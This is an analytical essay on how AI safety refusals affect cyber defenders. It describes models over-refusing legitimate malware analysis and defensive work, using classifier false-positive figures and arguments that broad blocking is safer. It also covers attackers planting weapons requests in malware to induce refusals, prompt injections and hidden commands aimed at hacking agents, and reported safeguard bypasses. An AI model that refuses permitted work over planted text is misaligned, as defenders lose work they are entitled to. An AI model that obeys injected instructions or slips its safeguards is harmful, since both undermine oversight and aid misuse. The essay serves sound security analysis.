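Suppose C_m is 50 and C_r is 1, so the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. If an anonymous request carries a 10% risk of misuse, the expected loss is 5 from answering and 0.9 from refusing, so the provider should refuse. If the same request comes from a requester the provider has verified, and the provider puts the risk at 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.05 from answering and about 1 from refusing, so the provider should help.

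The cut-off changes with the costs. These figures are also illustrative:

| Situation | C_m | C_r | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |
| Same request during an intrusion | 50 | 10 | 16.7% |
| Help that weaker models already give | 5 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Help with a far more destructive attack | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

A refused customer loses time, whereas the provider gets the blame if its model helps with an attack. A provider that counted only its own losses would therefore refuse too often, although losing customers gives it some reason to refuse less. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

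Anthropic similarly weighs harms against benefits to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. It prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. "High-risk dual use" covers exploit development and penetration testing, which Fable 5's classifiers also block. They block many but not all "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scans of public systems. The benign category includes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering, so by Anthropic's own definition, blocking ordinary malware analysis is a mistake. But debugging or improving malware is prohibited, and a request to do so may contain the same code as a request to analyze it.

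### Who wrote the text

The probability *p* concerns the person making the request, whereas text inside a submitted file is mainly evidence about the file's author. When a defender submits malware in which an attacker has planted a request for weapons instructions, the planted text is almost no evidence about the defender.

Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters. New evidence changes the odds of misuse as follows:

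new odds = old odds × P(text | misuser) / P(text | legitimate user)

Suppose the risk starts at 0.1%, and misusers are 200 times as likely as legitimate users to ask for weapons instructions in their own words. Such a request raises the risk to about 17%, far above the 2% cut-off. If the same words instead appear in a malware sample, and misusers are only twice as likely as legitimate users to submit such a sample, the risk rises to 0.2% and the provider should still help. In practice, misusers could be less likely than legitimate users to submit these samples, since defenders have more reason than most people to submit other people's malware.

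If a classifier scores words without considering who wrote them, an attacker can trigger it by putting a request for weapons instructions in a file the model reads. Making the classifier better at recognising such requests would not help, because the file does contain one.

A classifier that ignored everything labelled as a sample would create the opposite problem, because a misuser could put a forbidden request in the sample and ask the model to carry it out. The provider receives the file and the question from the same customer and usually can't check who wrote the file. As misusers learned to do this, the text in files would become better evidence about requesters, and the ratio would rise.

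The provider can avoid much of this problem by basing refusals on what the user wants done with the text. Reporting that a script contains a comment about nuclear weapons doesn't help anyone build one, whoever wrote the comment, but answering the comment might. The user's intent can still be unclear, since a criminal could submit his own malware to learn which features get it detected. But the planted comment does not make that more likely, so it is not a reason to withhold the report.

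The safeguards on Fable 5.1 have access to some of this context. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations. It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. A system that processes the whole conversation could learn to distinguish a request from a quotation. However, Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges and on variations that imitate jailbreaks. This training prepares them for users who disguise harmful requests, but it may prepare them less well for attackers who put conspicuous ones in files that innocent people will submit.

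### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has changed its safety training so that it depends less on guessing a user's intentions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, and illustrates the problem with guessing intentions using two versions of a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutral version in detail and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although both asked for the same information.

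OpenAI first shows a model the written safety policy along with a prompt, and the model reasons about whether to answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest an alternative. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains a new model on the resulting examples, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

In the second stage, the model practises on more prompts, and automatic graders score each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

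r = h × s

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Both earn a reward of 0.1. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. A complete malware report that gives no dangerous help could earn the full reward of 1, so the model would lose much of the available reward by refusing unnecessarily.

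General answers also change the provider's tradeoff. Suppose a general answer spares a legitimate user 70% of the loss from a refusal and gives a misuser only a tenth of the harmful help a full answer would. With the earlier values, its expected loss is 0.3(1 − p) + 5p. At a 10% risk of misuse, this is 0.77, compared with 0.9 for refusing and 5 for answering fully. The general answer is the best choice for risks between about 0.7% and 12%.

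Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers counted a prompt as dual-use if it seemed legitimate but a detailed answer could cause harm. On these prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3, and the pair that differed only in safety training also showed an improvement.

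People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Pair | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

These results are good for ordinary users but provide less evidence about defenders. In the controlled pair, automatic graders found only small gains in helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts. The large gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts, where advice and alternatives replaced flat refusals. The prompts also covered subjects such as hate speech and private information, and the results do not separate out cybersecurity.

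Safe-completion training could replace some refusals with general answers. This can be a problem for an analysis pipeline because its software can detect those refusals but can't detect that a general answer is less helpful.

Yuan and colleagues used prompts from ordinary users, not files with planted triggers. The closest public evidence is the TabooRAG study's test of GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, which OpenAI may have trained in a similar way. An unrelated harmful request in a retrieved document rarely stopped the model from answering, but a document that falsely presented the answer as restricted usually did. One might expect this from a model that judges its own answers, because a false legal restriction makes the answer look dangerous and an unrelated request does not.

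Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse to provide even general information that it would normally give if the user states a clear intention to cause harm. An attacker could also exploit this rule by planting such a statement in a file, which would trigger a refusal if the model mistook it for the user's own words.

### How verification changes the risk

A claim of authorisation is weak evidence because anyone can type one, and such claims did not reliably help defenders in the competition study. Verified access replaces the claim with a check that is harder to fake.

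An imperfect check can be enough. With the earlier figures, a provider has to reduce a 10% risk to below 2%, which a check achieves if legitimate users are about six times as likely as misusers to pass it. To reach 0.1%, they would have to be about 111 times as likely to pass. The benefit also depends on account security, because anyone who steals a verified account gets its privileges.

Verification can make things worse for legitimate users who do not obtain it. Suppose 10% of all users are misusers, and that four-fifths of legitimate users pass the check while no misusers do. Misusers then make up about 36% of unverified users, which gives the provider a reason to refuse this group more readily. The group would include small organisations that have never heard of the scheme and people it does not accept.

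### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Red also covers advanced security testing and vulnerability research.

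Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. OpenAI also requires a physical security key for signing in. Organisations apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work. OpenAI gives no target time for a decision and warns that buying its services does not guarantee approval.

After approval, refusals decrease only once an administrator has enabled the scheme for particular staff or projects and users have selected it for their requests. For API projects, the change can take 15 minutes to take effect. A team unaware of this during an intrusion could easily think its approval had failed.

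The Blue tier relaxes safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several earlier models. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. A malware analyst with only Blue access must therefore choose between the newest models and fewer refusals.

Even for the models it covers, Blue mainly removes the filters around the model, so trained refusals remain. Red provides models with different training, but these also vary in how many requests they complete. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, far fewer than GPT-5.6-Cyber.

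Approved users can also lose access. OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if their account no longer meets its security requirements, and fixing the problem does not automatically restore the approval. OpenAI also removed some individual users' access after an error in its verification process and asked them to apply again. A security team that relies on one employee's approval could lose access at a bad time.

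### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has offered three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but currently longer |
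| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Defense Access is enough for most of the work that refusal triggers would disrupt. Individuals need government-issued photo identification, and organisations need business registration details. Organisations must also use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in this tier, so some automated pipelines will need changes. Red Team applicants must provide further evidence, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.

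Defenders need to apply before they have an incident, because a two-day target for approval is slow during an attack. The intruder at Hugging Face was active for about four days. Approval may also take longer than the target, and an organisation that Anthropic turns down must wait seven days before it can reapply.

Some organisations will not qualify for access. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI does not offer its scheme in every region.

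The programme covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable. Before October it covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. Cisco Talos's approval may therefore not have changed Fable's safeguards at all, which may explain why it had so many blocked attempts with Fable despite using a verified account. Anthropic warns that some permitted work will still be refused or blocked even on the models the programme covers.

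### What verification leaves in place

Verified access is a much better remedy for accidental refusals than for those attackers trigger. Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards, and its biology safeguards apply in every tier, so a planted comment about biological weapons could still block an approved analyst's work. Attackers who know this have a reason to choose subjects outside cybersecurity.

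Anthropic also blocks any request that states a malicious intent, even from organisations with Specialized Access. This is sensible if the customer states the intent. If the statement is in a file, the safeguard has to detect that the customer did not write it, which is the same problem that verification was supposed to avoid.

Both schemes are mainly for an organisation's own staff, although many organisations buy malware scanning from a security company. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in services for customers and directs companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. It accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, and aims to process them in about a week. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, such as an assistant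 that answers questions about a suspicious file.

### How often classifiers block legitimate work

Anyone choosing a cut-off or a provider would want to know how many legitimate requests each classifier blocks. The figures that providers have publicised in 2026 are mostly for changes, without the starting rates.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with more precise cyber safeguards. Anthropic estimates in *Made with Fable 5.1* that Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. This could mean a fall from 10 interventions per 100 sessions to 4, or from 1 to 0.4.

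The announcement also calls this a 60% reduction in false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the fall came from a change in Anthropic's policy, which now lets Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code. If interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 30 of the 60 avoided interventions were on vulnerability searches, greater accuracy would account for only the other 30.

Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic considers these searches more typical of attackers, who often lack the source code. Malware analysts usually lack it too, and their task, though different, involves much of the same work on compiled code. They may therefore benefit less from the new policy than ordinary programmers do.

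The system card compares how often models block purely defensive coding sessions. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older Opus models and used a language model to identify the defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A defender who mainly wants to avoid blocks may therefore do better with a less capable model from the same company.

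Trained refusals and classifier blocks can change in different directions. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for harmless users, but the tenfold figure does not measure that friction.

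An average can hide a high refusal rate in one subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests by Vals AI in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered Fable's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On graduate-level science questions, however, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so it must have refused at least about 38% of them. These were not security questions, but refusals concentrated among malware analysts would be just as hard to see in a figure for all users.

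Reducing false positives would not necessarily reduce the refusals that attackers induce. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier so that it reacts about 85% less often to harmless questions about basic biology and medicine, and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful content. An attacker can plant text that is clearly harmful, such as a request for a biological weapon, so the retraining would do little for a defender whose file contains it.

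### The dispute over restrictions

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, because of a report that someone had bypassed their cyber safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

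Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, and C_m was small. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it reports that US government researchers who tested its safeguards considered them extremely strong.

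The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The episode shows why a provider might refuse more than the formula implies it should. Anthropic lost the use of its best models for almost three weeks because of one reported failure to block a request, whereas a single false positive does it very little harm. Defenders lost access during the suspension and met more false positives after it.

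The companies defend broad safeguards partly as necessary for releasing powerful models at all. Anthropic accepted more false positives with Fable 5 so that the public could use its other abilities. It also argues that a wide safety margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier can get answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. At the launch, Anthropic conceded that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", CyberScoop reported. OpenAI also acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, but warns that models with fewer safeguards carry greater risks of misuse and misaligned behaviour.

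Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have opposed the current restrictions. Hugging Face has also said it does not oppose safety measures. These positions are compatible, since one can support safeguards against misuse and still object to those that stop a victim from investigating an attack.

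The intrusion at Hugging Face can be used to argue for or against relaxing safeguards. Safeguards on hosted models obstructed the investigators, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that broke in. Verified access is the main compromise, and how much it helps defenders depends on how many can get it before they need it.

This dispute has rarely covered induced refusals. It mostly concerns safeguards that let too much through or block honest users by accident. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and invites researchers to submit them. The rating starts with how much capability a technique gives an attacker, and a technique that gives none is rated "Informational", the lowest category. A refusal trigger gives the attacker no new capability, so it would get this rating even if it could stop a defender's malware scanner.

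## Whether safety training favours attackers

Some security researchers argue that safety training helps attackers, because it restricts the models that defenders use while attackers can choose models without restrictions. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI describe an "asymmetric security burden", and Cisco Talos calls the problem "guardrail asymmetry". Extended to induced refusals, the argument runs:

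1. Attackers can use models that do not refuse.
2. Most defenders use models that do.
3. Attackers can predict what will make those models refuse.
4. Attackers can therefore stop defenders' models without hampering their own.
5. Safety training therefore shifts the balance towards attack.

Campbell and colleagues base their version of the argument on accidental refusals, so it does not require attackers to predict anything. They expect defenders' disadvantage to grow as both sides use autonomous agents, because attackers can choose an unrestricted model or train the refusals out of one, while company rules keep defenders on safety-trained models. Talos adds that an adversary might derail an investigation deliberately. Neither measured how much restrictions hamper attackers.

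### Who can avoid refusals

At least some attackers use open-weight models. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Unit 42 used these to identify the model as DeepSeek. Talos reports that state-sponsored groups banned by providers moved to models on their own machines, though it names no group. It believes attackers rarely need a jailbreak, because models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 already have far fewer restrictions.

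Some safety-trained models have also rarely refused offensive work. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 simulated attacks by four models, including versions of Claude and Gemini. The prompts called the work an authorised penetration test, an attack that the target's owner has approved to find weaknesses. No model needed more than one reminder of the authorisation to comply. In *PentestEval* (2025), models refused only 6 of 648 requests to write or revise an exploit.

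Newer hosted models can be much stricter. GPT-5.6 Sol completed hardly any of the advanced offensive requests in OpenAI's test, so an attacker who wants its help has to bypass its safeguards. Safeguards can be bypassed for some kinds of harm. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help planning physical attacks, such as a bombing. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the requests triggered safeguards on every platform, but the testers bypassed them all with common techniques and got a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. That time covers the whole task, so it does not show how much the safeguards slowed the testers.

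Talos also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap with the best hosted ones. If so, defenders lose little by switching to them, but if the gap is still large, attackers who switch give up useful abilities. Either way, the argument that safety training favours attackers holds only if attackers can switch more easily than defenders.

Safety training could plausibly favour attackers when the defender is a company without suitable hardware or staff. An attacker can also plan around whichever model is available, whereas a defender does not choose when an incident begins. But these obstacles come from money, expertise and timing as well as from safety training, and defenders can remove some of them in advance. Hugging Face was able to switch models during its investigation, and verified access helps some organisations that cannot switch.

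### What a trigger gains the attacker

Attackers can more easily predict which subjects providers restrict than what a particular scanner will do. Nearly every provider restricts help with weapons, yet the file that stopped Claude in JFrog's test did not stop ChatGPT or DeepSeek. An attacker who does not know which model the target uses cannot count on a refusal, and the text meant to trigger one may expose the file as malicious.

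Cisco Talos itself holds that defenders start with an advantage, because an intruder has to evade every control and a defender needs to notice only once. It worries that badly designed safeguards are eroding this advantage. How much a trigger erodes it depends on what other controls the defender has. Suppose an intruder has to pass four independent checks, each of which catches half of all intrusions. The chance of evading all four is

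0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If a trigger disables one of the checks, the intruder's chance of success doubles to 0.5³, or 12.5%, but the defender still catches 87.5% of intrusions. If the defender adds a search for planted text that finds the trigger half the time, the intruder's chance falls back to about 6%. But if a company relies on a single AI scanner that fails open, a reliable trigger raises the intruder's chance from 50% to 100%.

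### Triggers against an attacker's agent

Attackers also use safety-trained models, so defenders can plant refusal triggers too. Rao and colleagues present Acoda as protection for proprietary code, although malware authors could use the same changes. *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs*, a post on danq.me, describes a similar attempt with prose. After reading about the text in the Hades packages, the blogger put weapons material into a draft post and asked Claude to summarise the draft. Safeguards blocked the request with both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. The blogger reports no test without the weapons material. The blogger also expects an unrestricted model to ignore that material.

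To stop an agent during an attack, the defender has to put the trigger where the agent will read it. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky planted text in file names, web pages and the messages that servers display at login. One of the 15 techniques they studied uses text meant to set off the agent's own safeguards, such as a question about explosives or a notice that forbids security testing.

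They tested this technique on agents using GPT-4o, with and without prompt injection. They also tried two ways of protecting the agent, which were to mark the target's text with delimiters and to add a reminder to the agent's instructions. The table shows how often the trigger worked:

| Protection for the agent | Trigger alone | Trigger with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 70.7% |
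| Delimiters | 25.6% | 44.0% |
| Reminder | 33.3% | 56.0% |

These results are for the techniques and locations that had worked best in earlier trials. Prompt injection made most of the other techniques less effective, often because the model detected the manipulation and refused to continue. Refusal is the goal of a refusal trigger, which may explain why injection helped so much here.

An agent may meet several triggers during one attack. If each stops the agent with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* triggers stop it with probability

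1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* = 0.326 and *k* = 5, this is about 86%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that recognises one trigger as a trap is likely to recognise the next. If the agent's model never refuses, *p* is zero and extra triggers make no difference.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested complete attacks on 11 practice machines. With ten traps on each machine, the hacking agent PentestGPT failed every time. But the traps came from a mix of techniques, many of which feed the agent false information, so this result does not show that refusals stopped it.

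Other early defences tried to redirect the agent. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes hiding instructions in a server's banner, where an attacker's scan would pick them up. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese present Mantis, a system that offers the agent an easy target. Once the agent breaks in, Mantis either sends it through an endless set of folders or tricks it into giving the defender control of the attacker's machine. Mantis worked in about 95% of runs and cut the attackers' success rate to below 3%, from 60% to 100% depending on the agent and the target.

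Safety training made part of the Mantis defence harder. When Mantis openly told an agent to run a command that would compromise the attacker's machine, the agent was more likely to reject it as malicious. The researchers had to hide the command in a file that the agent would download and run without reading.

Those agents used models from 2024, and developers now train models to resist such instructions. *Say Shibboleth* also cites a hacking agent that identified 97% of open-source honeypots (decoy systems) when its prompt contained clues for spotting them, compared with 19% without the clues.

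Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested four kinds of stop signal on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. Each agent was carrying out a harmful task on the web and met the signal on the second page it visited. Some agents refused the task before they reached the signal, so the researchers adjusted for this:

adjusted halt rate = K / (1 − I)

Here *K* is the share of all runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it met the signal, and *I* is the share in which it had already refused. If agents refuse beforehand in 40% of runs and stop at the signal in another 30%, the adjusted rate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. Lee and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the model, and that every signal also stopped agents doing legitimate work. A company that plants triggers on its own servers might therefore stop its customers' agents, or its own defending model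 if that model later reads the text during an investigation.

Decoys that rely on false information can work on a model that never refuses. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a model plan decoys from a web application's source code. Their system then sent every client it had confirmed as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. On 40 tasks, this defence reduced Claude Opus 4.8's break-ins to the real application from 26 to 5. Break-ins by the attack framework ARTEX fell from 20 to none, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the decoys, its exploit worked on the copy, so the agent was still attacking but had the wrong target.

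Refusal triggers work best against attackers who use safety-trained models, and providers' restrictions already hamper many of these attackers. Attackers who have moved to unrestricted models, as the asymmetry argument assumes, avoid both the triggers and the restrictions.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

People who make the asymmetry argument often combine the claim that refusals sometimes hurt defenders with the stronger claims that attackers can cause refusals at will and that safety training shifts the overall balance towards attack.

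The student competition and the Hugging Face investigation show that refusals sometimes hurt defenders, though the size of the harm is uncertain. Researchers still have to distinguish refusals from technical faults. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, but the published version withdraws that figure because overloaded Anthropic servers caused the failures.

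To show that attackers can cause refusals at will, testers would have to give security products in current use the same malware with and without a trigger and compare the results. They would have to choose the trigger without first trying it on the product, since real attackers can rarely test theirs in advance. Nobody has published such a test. The script that Help Net Security reported from Ukraine is evidence that attackers have tried to cause refusals, but not that they can do so reliably.

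The claim about the overall balance needs evidence about both sides. Let *D* be the average extra harm per attack that results from defenders' refusals. Let *u* be the share of attacks whose perpetrators already use unrestricted models, and let *G* be the average extra harm that each of the other attacks would do if the restrictions disappeared. Safety training then favours attackers if

D > (1 − u)G

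The asymmetry argument in effect rests on the assumption that *u* is 1, in which case any obstruction of defenders favours attackers. If *u* is smaller, the answer depends on the other quantities. For example, if *D* is 1 and *G* is 4, safety training favours attackers only when more than 75% of attacks already use unrestricted models. Even this threshold may be too low, because attackers who now use open-weight models might switch to stronger hosted ones if those stopped refusing.

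No study has measured all three quantities. Researchers could estimate *D* and *G* by staging the same attacks with restrictions on the attackers' models, on the defenders' models, on both and on neither. To estimate *u*, they would need to know which models real attackers use. The fingerprinting method in *Say Shibboleth* could help. It used an agent's behaviour on a decoy server to identify the agent's model from 15 candidates, and was right about 90% of the time.

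Experts cited in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security practices and policy can largely control the risks of AI hacking. If they are right, *D* may be small, because other controls catch what a refusing model misses. But *G* may be small for the same reason, so it would still be unclear which side gains more from safety training.

### Resemblance and better disguises

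Campbell and colleagues object that models judge a request by its resemblance to harmful ones. They do not propose ending refusal training, but they want developers to train models on past over-refusals and on longer conversations that reveal the user's purpose. Talos also accepts the need for safeguards but wants each organisation to control its own.

Resemblance to a harmful request is a good explanation for refusals caused by comments about weapons, since a malware report would not help anyone build a weapon. It is a weaker explanation when the request is to explain a working exploit, because the answer could help an attacker. In that case the provider is unsure who is asking, and a model cannot resolve that by understanding the file better.

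A more capable model is likely to escape some triggers but not all. In experiments on question-answering systems, GPT-5.2 usually resisted the crude trigger that stopped a weaker model, but TabooRAG's better-disguised trigger still worked on it. These results support a more limited conclusion than that of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, who expect the weakness to persist in future models because safeguards react to predictable cues.

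Such a disguise should be harder to write when the model is analysing malware. A capable model that expects hostile files could treat a claim that the code is confidential or illegal to discuss as another reason for suspicion. But the provider would also have to improve any separate safety classifier.
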